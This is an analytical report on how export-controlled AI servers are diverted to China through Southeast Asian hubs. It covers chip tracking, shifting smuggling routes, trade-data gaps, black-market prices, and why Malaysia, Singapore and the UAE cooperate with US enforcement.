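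Industry statements conflict on whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's November announcement makes his account more credible.

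### Objections from governments and companies

Host governments can object that foreign officials have no right to inspect companies on their soil. Inspecting only with consent resolves the legal objection, and a host can send its own officers along. But a data center isn't very free to refuse, since it may lose its supply of chips if it does. A government that wants more control could inspect the data centers itself and share the results, though BIS would then have to trust its work.

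China objects to chip tracking as well as inspection visits. Beijing summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over American tracking plans and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Customers in other countries, such as Singapore or Malaysia, may also wonder what other data an American tracking tool sends back.

Data center operators worry about confidentiality because they have promised to protect their customers' business, and an inspector who asks who rents which servers may learn a good deal about it. For checks of location alone, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reasonably argues that a chip's approximate region reveals less than the power and temperature data operators already collect. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even less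 intrusive idea, in which machines confirm that they are still near one another without revealing where they are. Neither resolves the confidentiality concern for remote rental, because there the inspector needs to know who the customer is.

Nvidia's main public objection has been security. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. A tool that only reports location doesn't need the power to shut a chip down, so the objection applies much more to kill switches than to Fleet Intelligence. But attackers can probe any software that answers messages from outside, and some military and research sites keep their computers off the internet. Inspectors would still have to visit those sites with a list of serial numbers.

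## Where diversion routes move after a crackdown

Permits and inspections deter smugglers only in the countries that use them, so a smuggler who finds Malaysia too risky can try Indonesia. Researchers who study illegal markets call this displacement the "balloon effect", a term that *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) applies to sanctions evasion. The evidence of displacement is weaker for AI servers than one might expect, mainly because traders were already using several countries before any of them cracked down. There is better evidence that enforcement helped make smuggled servers scarcer and more expensive in 2026.

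### How to recognize displacement

If server imports to Indonesia double after Malaysia starts opening more crates, diversion may have moved to Indonesia, or Indonesia may just be building data centers. The increase is displacement only if shipments through Malaysia fell, Indonesia's imports rose by more than its own demand explains, and something connects the two changes, such as the same buyers, the same model of server or a switch within weeks of the crackdown.

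New court cases are a poor substitute for this evidence, because the number of smuggled servers investigators find depends on how hard they look. If 1,000 smuggled servers pass through a country every year and investigators find 10% of them one year and 25% the next, the number found rises from 100 to 250 with no change in the trade. A difference that large is plausible. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with 25% as its central guess.

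The two explanations are especially hard to separate just after a crackdown. Smugglers have a reason to move, and the police have newly seized phones and bank records that can lead them to routes that already existed. Dating each case by when the goods moved, rather than when prosecutors announced it, helps separate the two.

### Malaysia's trade figures

The clearest sign of diversion in trade data is a mismatch between two countries' records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs about a shipment but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs, because China does not enforce the American ban.

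Some of the $3.2 billion gap may come from legitimate trade. Customs services usually record imports by the country that made the goods, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can count as Malaysian in China's figures, while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The gap still suggests that Malaysia was a major route. It does not show whether the route moved, because the total combines both years. Comparing monthly figures from before and after July 2025, when Malaysia introduced its export permit, would be a much better test.

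At first glance, Malaysia's GPU imports suggest that diversion moved there from Singapore. In March 2025, just after Singapore's raids, Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia more than tripled from the previous month to almost $2 billion, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) puts the total for January to April at $6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024.

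The servers in the Singapore case were already going to Malaysia, so describing a move from Singapore to Malaysia would count one route twice. Buyers also had a reason to hurry before May 15, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to cap Malaysia's supply of chips. Many of the GPUs had a lawful use in Malaysia too. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) notes that the country is a center of AI server production. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Chinese internet companies have spent the past two years building data centers in Southeast Asia.

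### Routes by date of shipment

The table lists the main documented routes by when the goods moved. Most of the court cases are unproven.

| Route to China | When the goods moved | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | July and October 2024 | Part of six shipments worth $642,060 |
| Thailand and Malaysia | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 A100 chips |
| Singapore and Hong Kong | November 2024 | 60 boards for up to eight H100 chips each |
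| Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
| Taiwan and an unnamed Southeast Asian country | 2024 to 2025 | Up to $2.5 billion of servers |
| Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong | Planned from July 2025 | 58 servers |

The first three routes were in use before Singapore's raids. All Eyes on Wagner found the Vietnamese shipments in export records (*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia*, 2025). Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) describes the Florida case involving the 400 A100s. The Wire China reports that a courier flew the H100 boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. If prosecutors had announced all three cases in 2026, the routes would have looked new.

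Indonesia is the best candidate for a case of displacement, because the group in Taiwan's B300 case planned its exports in the same month that Malaysia introduced its permit. But nothing links the two events. The group had gained control of its Japanese company around February 2025, five months before the permit, and prosecutors have not suggested that it used Malaysia.

The evidence on India is thin. A September 2026 report by the research group C4ADS gives a combined total of $13.4 million for Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years, which is less than 0.5 percent of the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records. Besides the Florida case, MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) describes charges against three people who allegedly tried to buy chips in California and send them through Thailand. The charges date from March 2026, but the alleged plan may be much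 older.

The largest case is the American prosecution over Supermicro servers. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the servers often went from American assembly plants to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia and on to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

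That burst began two months after Singapore's raids, so Chinese buyers who had lost their suppliers in Singapore may have turned to this company. But the company had been buying servers since 2024, and the department named no such customers in its announcement. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Epoch AI thinks the restriction made smuggling more attractive, which could also explain the timing. Whatever the reason, Singapore's arrests don't seem to have deterred this group.

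Crackdowns didn't reduce total smuggling, if Epoch AI's estimates are roughly right. Its central estimates of the computing power smuggled are equivalent to 159,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The ranges are wide, and Epoch AI's map of routes depends heavily on two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90% of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions. The Megaspeed entry rests on a Bloomberg report that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing GPUs may not have gone to China.

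### Sanctioned goods on their way to Russia

Economists have much better evidence of displacement in trade with Russia. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) studied monthly exports before and after the sanctions of March 2022. Their data covered 5,369 product categories from January 2017 to December 2022, according to their presentation of the work. EU exports to Russia dropped sharply, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. With data this detailed, researchers can check whether the goods that stopped going to Russia are the same ones its neighbors started buying.

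In a later version, Chupilkin and colleagues also compared exporters' records with those of the destination countries. Goods that left for the three neighbors by way of Russia but never arrived made up around half of the total. The same kind of comparison exposed the gap in Malaysia's figures, except that here the goods appeared only in the exporting country's records.

Displacement was only partial, though. In *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, Usov reports that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where all three economists held posts, described the trade used for evasion as limited in scale. How much trade moves also depends on the goods. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) calculates that coalition countries cut their purchases of Russian crude oil by about 2 million barrels a day, and that buyers in Asia and Oceania took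 about 1.8 million of those barrels. For machinery and specialized inputs, the paper assumes that 50% to 80% of the lost trade never comes back. AI servers are closer to machinery than to oil because they come from a few manufacturers that can refuse to sell.

Russia's neighbors also had an advantage that Malaysia lacks. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods cross their borders with minimal checks, according to GTR's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs*. A server going from Malaysia to China has to pass through Malaysian customs. But open borders aren't essential, since traders have also used Turkey and the UAE, which are outside the union. Turkey's exports to both Russia and Central Asia rose, according to bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*. Pressure has not closed the Central Asian route. The Caspian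 Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* cites a report that flows of some high-priority goods from the region to Russia increased in 2025.

Trade statistics are less useful for detecting diverted servers. A sudden rise in electronics imports stands out in a small economy like Kyrgyzstan's, but Malaysia's lawful trade in servers is worth billions of dollars. At $400,000 each, the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case would be about 1,300 machines, which a few cargo planes could carry. A shift of that size could easily go unnoticed in trade statistics.

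The two smuggling trades also overlap. In *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese business records, identifies Chinese resellers that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. At least one says it got its chips from Malaysia.

### What prices in China show

Enforcement can help even if every smuggler finds a new route, because the new route is usually worse. A longer journey means more brokers to pay and more customs officers who might open the crate. If the risk of seizure is 5% at each border, crossing three borders instead of one raises the total risk to about 14%. Delay costs money too. In April 2026, a server with eight B300 chips rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month in China, so a three-month delay would cost the owner up to 570,000 yuan in rent, about 8% of the server's price.

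The difference between the price in China and the American price has grown greatly, which suggests that smugglers can't switch routes cheaply. If they could, the two prices would stay close. Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) give the figures for late 2025 and April 2026, and Ferreira (2026) gives those for November in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

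| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Compared with the US price | Share of servers a smuggler could lose and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | 1.2 times | 15% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | 1.9 times | 46% |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 times | 80% or more |

The last column is 1 − *C*/*P*, where *C* is the US price and *P* is the price in China. It assumes that the smuggler pays the US price, and it excludes freight, brokers' fees and the risk of prison.

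The people closest to the trade attribute the shortage to enforcement. Reuters' sources said it followed the Supermicro arrests in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, the Financial Times found that investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia had then dried up re-export routes. This is the best evidence that action in transit countries reduced supply rather than just moving it.

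But demand was also rising. Reuters' sources cited Chinese technology companies' need for computing power as well, and Chinese customs were blocking H200 chips that Washington had approved for sale. Comparing prices in the two countries rules out worldwide causes, such as the cost of memory, but not these causes specific to China. Separating the effects of enforcement and demand would require knowing how many smuggled servers were sold, because tighter enforcement tends to reduce sales and stronger demand tends to increase them.

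Nobody appears to have published sales figures for 2026. 方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that resellers in Shenzhen said B300 servers were out of stock, which suggests that supply had fallen. The $3 million price in the title may therefore be an asking price that few people have paid. B300 rents in China rose almost 10% after mid-November, while American rents fell about 7% from October. Part of the rise in China probably reflects the new US limits on renting chips abroad, which pushed Chinese customers toward computers at home.

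High prices also make smuggling more profitable. At late 2025 prices, a 14% risk of seizure would have wiped out nearly all of a smuggler's margin. At November 2026 prices, a group could lose four servers out of five and still recover what it had paid. Seizures alone are therefore unlikely to keep supply down for long, and the risk of arrest has to rise too if supply is to stay down.

### Customs cooperation and the next test

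Customs services in neighboring countries could find missing servers much faster than economists can. If Taiwan sent Malaysia the serial numbers of departing servers, Malaysian officers could look for them in both arriving and outgoing cargo.

The public signs of cooperation mostly involve police or the United States. Singapore's police had asked Malaysia for information by March 2025, and Indonesia raided Megaspeed's subsidiary during an inquiry that the FBI had requested. In November 2026 Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling. None of these is a routine exchange of shipment data, though customs services may share such data without announcing it. Malaysia seized servers in October 2026 that had come from another Asian country, for example, and it is unclear whether Malaysian officials alerted that country's customs service. In July 2026,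 C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) was still calling on BIS and governments in Southeast Asia to coordinate.

Smugglers may soon need new routes. After the American rule of November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to AFP's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Yicai Global describes the suspension as temporary. BIS did not publish its evidence for each country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS had already seen smugglers moving between countries.

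The suspension is a better test of displacement than any earlier crackdown because it affects four hubs at once and has a clear starting date. If smugglers move, server imports should jump in early 2027 in countries that the rule doesn't name, such as Vietnam, India or Japan. China should also record more servers arriving from those countries than they record sending to China. This gap would be more convincing than a jump in imports, which could also happen lawfully if data center companies that can no longer get chips in Malaysia build in India instead.

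## Why aspiring AI hubs cooperate and where they stop

Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE want to host data centers and need American chips to fill them. China is the largest trading partner of all three, and many of the data centers' customers are Chinese. The three governments lose fairly little by helping Washington stop smuggling, because smuggled servers bring little money to the countries they pass through. They would lose much more by turning away Chinese companies that rent computing power, because lawful data centers bring in a great deal of money.

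### What each country could lose

Southeast Asia attracted data centers partly by staying friendly with both the United States and China. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes the region as a place where American computing could serve Chinese demand. The UAE took a similar approach until the Emirati AI company G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers.

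| | Singapore | Malaysia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center business | Company headquarters, banks and operators | RM95.8 billion (US$22.8 billion) of projects approved in the first half of 2026 | A planned five-gigawatt campus; $15.2 billion of Microsoft spending by the end of 2029 |
| Access to US chips | License needed, except for American companies | License needed, except for American companies | No license needed for approved buyers |
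| Chinese customers | No separate estimate | About half of capacity, by an industry estimate | No public estimate |
| Position on taking sides | Does not enforce US controls but will help American officials do so | "Trading nation" open to investors | G42 chose American suppliers; the country still trades with both |

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. She puts Malaysia and Thailand above 45%, so the combined share in Singapore and Indonesia must be below 32%.

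Singapore's exposure is partly financial. Garcia Herrero reports that Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of the US$48 billion that groups of lenders have put into the region's data centers since 2023, and names Singapore's and Malaysia's banks as especially exposed. A bank in Singapore can therefore lose money on an empty data hall in Johor even if no chips enter Singapore.

None of the three could easily switch to Chinese chips. Garcia Herrero reports that leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, which is several years old. An operator would need roughly two to four of the Chinese chips to match one H100, and Chinese companies want them too.

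On November 24, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, repeated that Singapore does not enforce American controls but said it was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to Wong Pei Ting's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). Singapore would supply information and leave the penalties to Washington. This keeps its legal position intact, although the distinction might not matter to a Chinese company that lost its chips because of that information.

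Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on November 13, "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments." He added that his government wanted companies to follow the rules.

The UAE is harder to compare because G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers while the country kept its ties to China. G42 had a strong reason to drop those suppliers, since Washington could withhold nearly all the advanced chips the company wanted.

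### Malaysia's data center boom

Teoh reports that data center approvals in Malaysia rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 (0.4% of all approved investment) to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (nearly 44%). Approvals since 2021 total RM385.7 billion (US$92.1 billion), according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that data centers now also contribute visibly to economic growth.

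Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating in November, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). All 117 could eventually draw about 23,500 megawatts. The industry estimates current capacity at 1,400 megawatts, or about 6% of that. Malaysia therefore has much more to lose from a shortage of future chips than from trouble at its existing sites.

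The boom may have been cooling before the Megaspeed scandal. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts approvals at RM123.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion per quarter in the first half. A few very large projects can distort a single quarter, but investors were already asking about financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

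Malaysia also depends on both American and Chinese investors. The United States was its largest foreign investor across all industries in those nine months, with about RM60 billion of approved projects. China and Singapore followed with around RM38 billion each, though some of the Singaporean money may come from companies with Chinese ties.

### Falling shares and stalled loans in November 2026

YTL Power, a Malaysian utility with data centers in Johor, lost an eighth of its market value, RM5.5 billion (about US$1.3 billion), in the week of November 10. Investors were trying to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site. YTL Power called claims that its data centers had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Star's *YTL Power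 denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026).

Before BIS published its license requirement on November 16, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. Lenders had stopped because they expected new controls and did not know what those would cover. One investment banker said that no lender will deal with a company once the United States opens an investigation into it.

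A former manager of a Malaysian data center project was gloomier, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he also said that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, because the possible profit can exceed the penalty for not using it. Some of the capacity that isn't built may therefore never have had a customer.

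Private companies reacted quickly after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates. DayOne, a large data center operator based in Singapore, moved to end an 18-megawatt lease to Speedmatrix and began telling its lenders on November 24, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At about 14 kilowatts a server, that could power at most 1,300 servers. DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States, so it had much to lose by keeping a blacklisted tenant.

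### China's response

China objected publicly on November 17, the day after BIS released the rule. Its commerce ministry asked for talks and promised "countermeasures" if the United States went ahead, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ministry also said the rule broke agreements between the two presidents and put the world's chip supply at risk.

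Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of interfering in China's normal trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's response to earlier American steps in June 2026 was milder. The commerce ministry urged the United States to "correct its erroneous practices" but did not threaten to retaliate, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

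In November, both ministries criticized Washington but not Singapore or Malaysia. China may be pressing those two governments privately, or waiting to see how far they help. It also has a practical reason to stay on good terms with them, since punishing them could put its access to computing power at risk. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad. She adds that about two-thirds of its overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, which makes the region's share roughly 15% of all the computing power China uses.

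China could instead retaliate against the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. By early December it had not announced countermeasures specific to the rule. A broad restriction could still hurt factories in Malaysia and Singapore, even if China did not target either country.

### An illustration of when turning away Chinese customers pays

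A threat strong enough to make a government police smuggling may not be strong enough to make it give up Chinese customers. Suppose a country's data centers earn 100 a year, all of them need American chips, and half of the income comes from Chinese customers. Washington demands that the country turn those customers away and threatens to cut off all American chips if it refuses.

If the country agrees, it keeps 50. If it refuses, it keeps 100 when Washington does nothing and 0 when Washington carries out the threat. With *p* as the probability of a cutoff after a refusal, the expected income from refusing is

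100 × (1 − *p*)

Agreeing has the higher expected payoff when 50 > 100 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one half. A government that thinks Washington is probably bluffing (*p* below one half) therefore does better by keeping its Chinese customers.

If Washington asks only for action against smuggling, and inspectors, permits and shipping delays cost 2 out of the 100, the country keeps 98 by agreeing. Agreeing is therefore the better choice if refusing carries more than a 2% chance of a cutoff. The figure of 2 is invented, but the real cost is probably small because these governments earn little from smuggled servers.

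In this simple version, the break-even probability equals the share of income the country would give up. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What the government is asked to do | Assumption | Chance of a cutoff above which agreeing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stop smuggling | Costs 2% of income | 2% |
| Turn away Chinese customers | They provide 32% of income | 32% |
| Turn away Chinese customers | They provide 50% | 50% |
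| Turn away Chinese customers | They provide 63% | 63% |
| Turn away Chinese customers | They provide 50%, and other customers replace half of that | 25% |
| Turn away Chinese customers | They provide 50%, and installed chips preserve 40% of income after a cutoff | 83% |
| Turn away Chinese customers | They provide 50%, and there is a 20% chance of a cutoff even if the government agrees | 60% |

Installed chips matter a lot in the short run because they keep running after a ban on new shipments. If they could preserve half or more of the income, turning away Chinese customers would not be worthwhile even if a cutoff were certain. But chips age, and Malaysia has built only a small part of what it has approved, so a minister thinking about the next ten years should take the threat more seriously than one thinking about the next budget.

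The last row is the most awkward for Washington because Singapore and Malaysia both acted against diversion and still came under a license requirement in November 2026. A license requirement is much milder than a cutoff, but the two governments may have concluded that agreeing to American demands does not guarantee chips.

The calculation leaves out some other things:

- **Ordinary computing.** Some Malaysian data centers run social media and online shopping services, and much of that work does not need restricted AI chips. A cutoff would hurt them less.
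- **Other penalties.** Washington could raise tariffs as well as withhold chips, and China could respond by cutting trade or investment in other industries.
- **Attitudes to risk.** A government might accept a certain loss of 50 to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, especially if local banks had lent heavily to the industry.

### Did governments act on smuggling first?

Under this calculation, governments would police smuggling before turning away lawful Chinese tenants. Malaysia followed that order. It introduced its export permit in July 2025 and seized servers in June and October 2026. It did not tell operators to avoid particular tenants until November 24, 2026, after BIS had added those companies to the Entity List.

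Even then it advised operators to avoid seven named companies, not Chinese customers in general. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had said that data centers should comply with the new American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he also said "We cannot simply accuse" and asked for evidence before acting on re-exports.

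Singapore raided suspected server traders in February 2025 and has since charged several of them. It does not appear to have told data centers to refuse lawful Chinese tenants.

The UAE fits the calculation, even though G42 removed its Chinese suppliers before the country is known to have prosecuted anyone for diverting AI chips. G42 needed a license for every shipment of advanced chips, so refusing American terms would very likely have left it without them. Giving up equipment suppliers and investments may also have cost it much less than losing half of its customers would have.

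This is fairly weak support for the prediction. Renting chips to Chinese companies was legal under American rules until November 2026, and almost any government would act on suspected fraud before restricting legal business. The United States also asked for help with smuggling first, so the governments may simply have responded to requests in the order they arrived.

A better test of Malaysia's cooperation will come after February 17, 2027, when data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the size threshold will need an American license. If BIS refuses a license and the operator keeps serving the Chinese company, Malaysia will have to decide whether to help enforce the rule against a business that is legal under Malaysian law.

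### Reputation, law, staff and local business

Concern for its reputation probably explains Singapore's behavior better than fear of losing chips. Singapore receives few of Nvidia's chips, yet it made arrests more than a year before Malaysia announced its first airport seizure. Its economy depends on contracts and banking, so it has a strong interest in punishing people who lie to suppliers. Protecting its reputation gives it no reason to expel tenants who have told the truth, so concerns about reputation and cost would lead to much the same policy.

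Domestic law explains some of the limits. Malaysia could only advise operators on November 24 because no Malaysian law bans tenants for being on an American list. On November 12 Johari said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But Malaysia introduced its export permit within weeks, so it could probably have acted on tenants earlier if it had wanted to.

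A shortage of inspectors is a less convincing reason. A small team could visit all 55 operating data centers in a year by inspecting about one a week. It would need many more people to check thousands of serial numbers and trace the owners of shell companies, but not to send every operator a questionnaire.

Local businesses had good reason to discourage scrutiny while Chinese demand was rising, because landlords wanted tenants and banks wanted borrowers with signed leases. The threat of American penalties changed those incentives. DayOne's decision illustrates this change, but the American listing may not have been the only cause, since Malaysia issued its advice on the day the company began contacting lenders.

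DayOne also has a much larger Chinese connection than Speedmatrix. Garcia Herrero says its main tie to China is through ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DayOne does not appear to have announced a break with ByteDance. Dropping one blacklisted tenant costs an operator far less than dropping its main source of Chinese business, and governments face the same difference.

### Whether American policy will last

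A government has less reason to give up Chinese customers if it expects the US to reverse its policy. The Trump administration had already scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, and in 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. A Malaysian operator could reasonably ask why it should turn away a Chinese tenant that might get permission to buy chips directly. One reason is that BIS still presumes it will refuse sales of faster chips such as the B300, but the policy looks less firm than a general ban would.

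The November rule was also unusual because BIS did not write it. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that they had never seen this before. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over how to regulate chip sales abroad. On November 23, the day BIS listed Megaspeed, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump publicly called for his return. Huang had been the industry's best-known critic of chip controls.

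There is also evidence on the other side. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump did not withdraw the rule to please Xi, and BIS listed Megaspeed four days after the meeting. Congress was also preparing to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, and a president cannot cancel a law as easily as a regulation.

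Another of Trump's plans, announced in November, reduces the reward for cooperating because it would restrict American companies from building data centers overseas. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimates that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua. Kenanga assumed that American cloud companies could move 36% of their overseas capacity home, which implies that these companies account for a little over a quarter of Malaysia's planned capacity. Malaysia would need some of them to fill the space that Chinese tenants left. The administration has not settled the details, and Kenanga expects to know more in 2027.

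Doubt about American policy gives governments a reason to wait. The trade truce between the United States and China ends on January 10, 2027, more than five weeks before existing data centers need their licenses. Malaysia loses little by waiting until the truce ends. An operator that cancels a long lease in December may not get the tenant back if the two presidents reach a deal in January.
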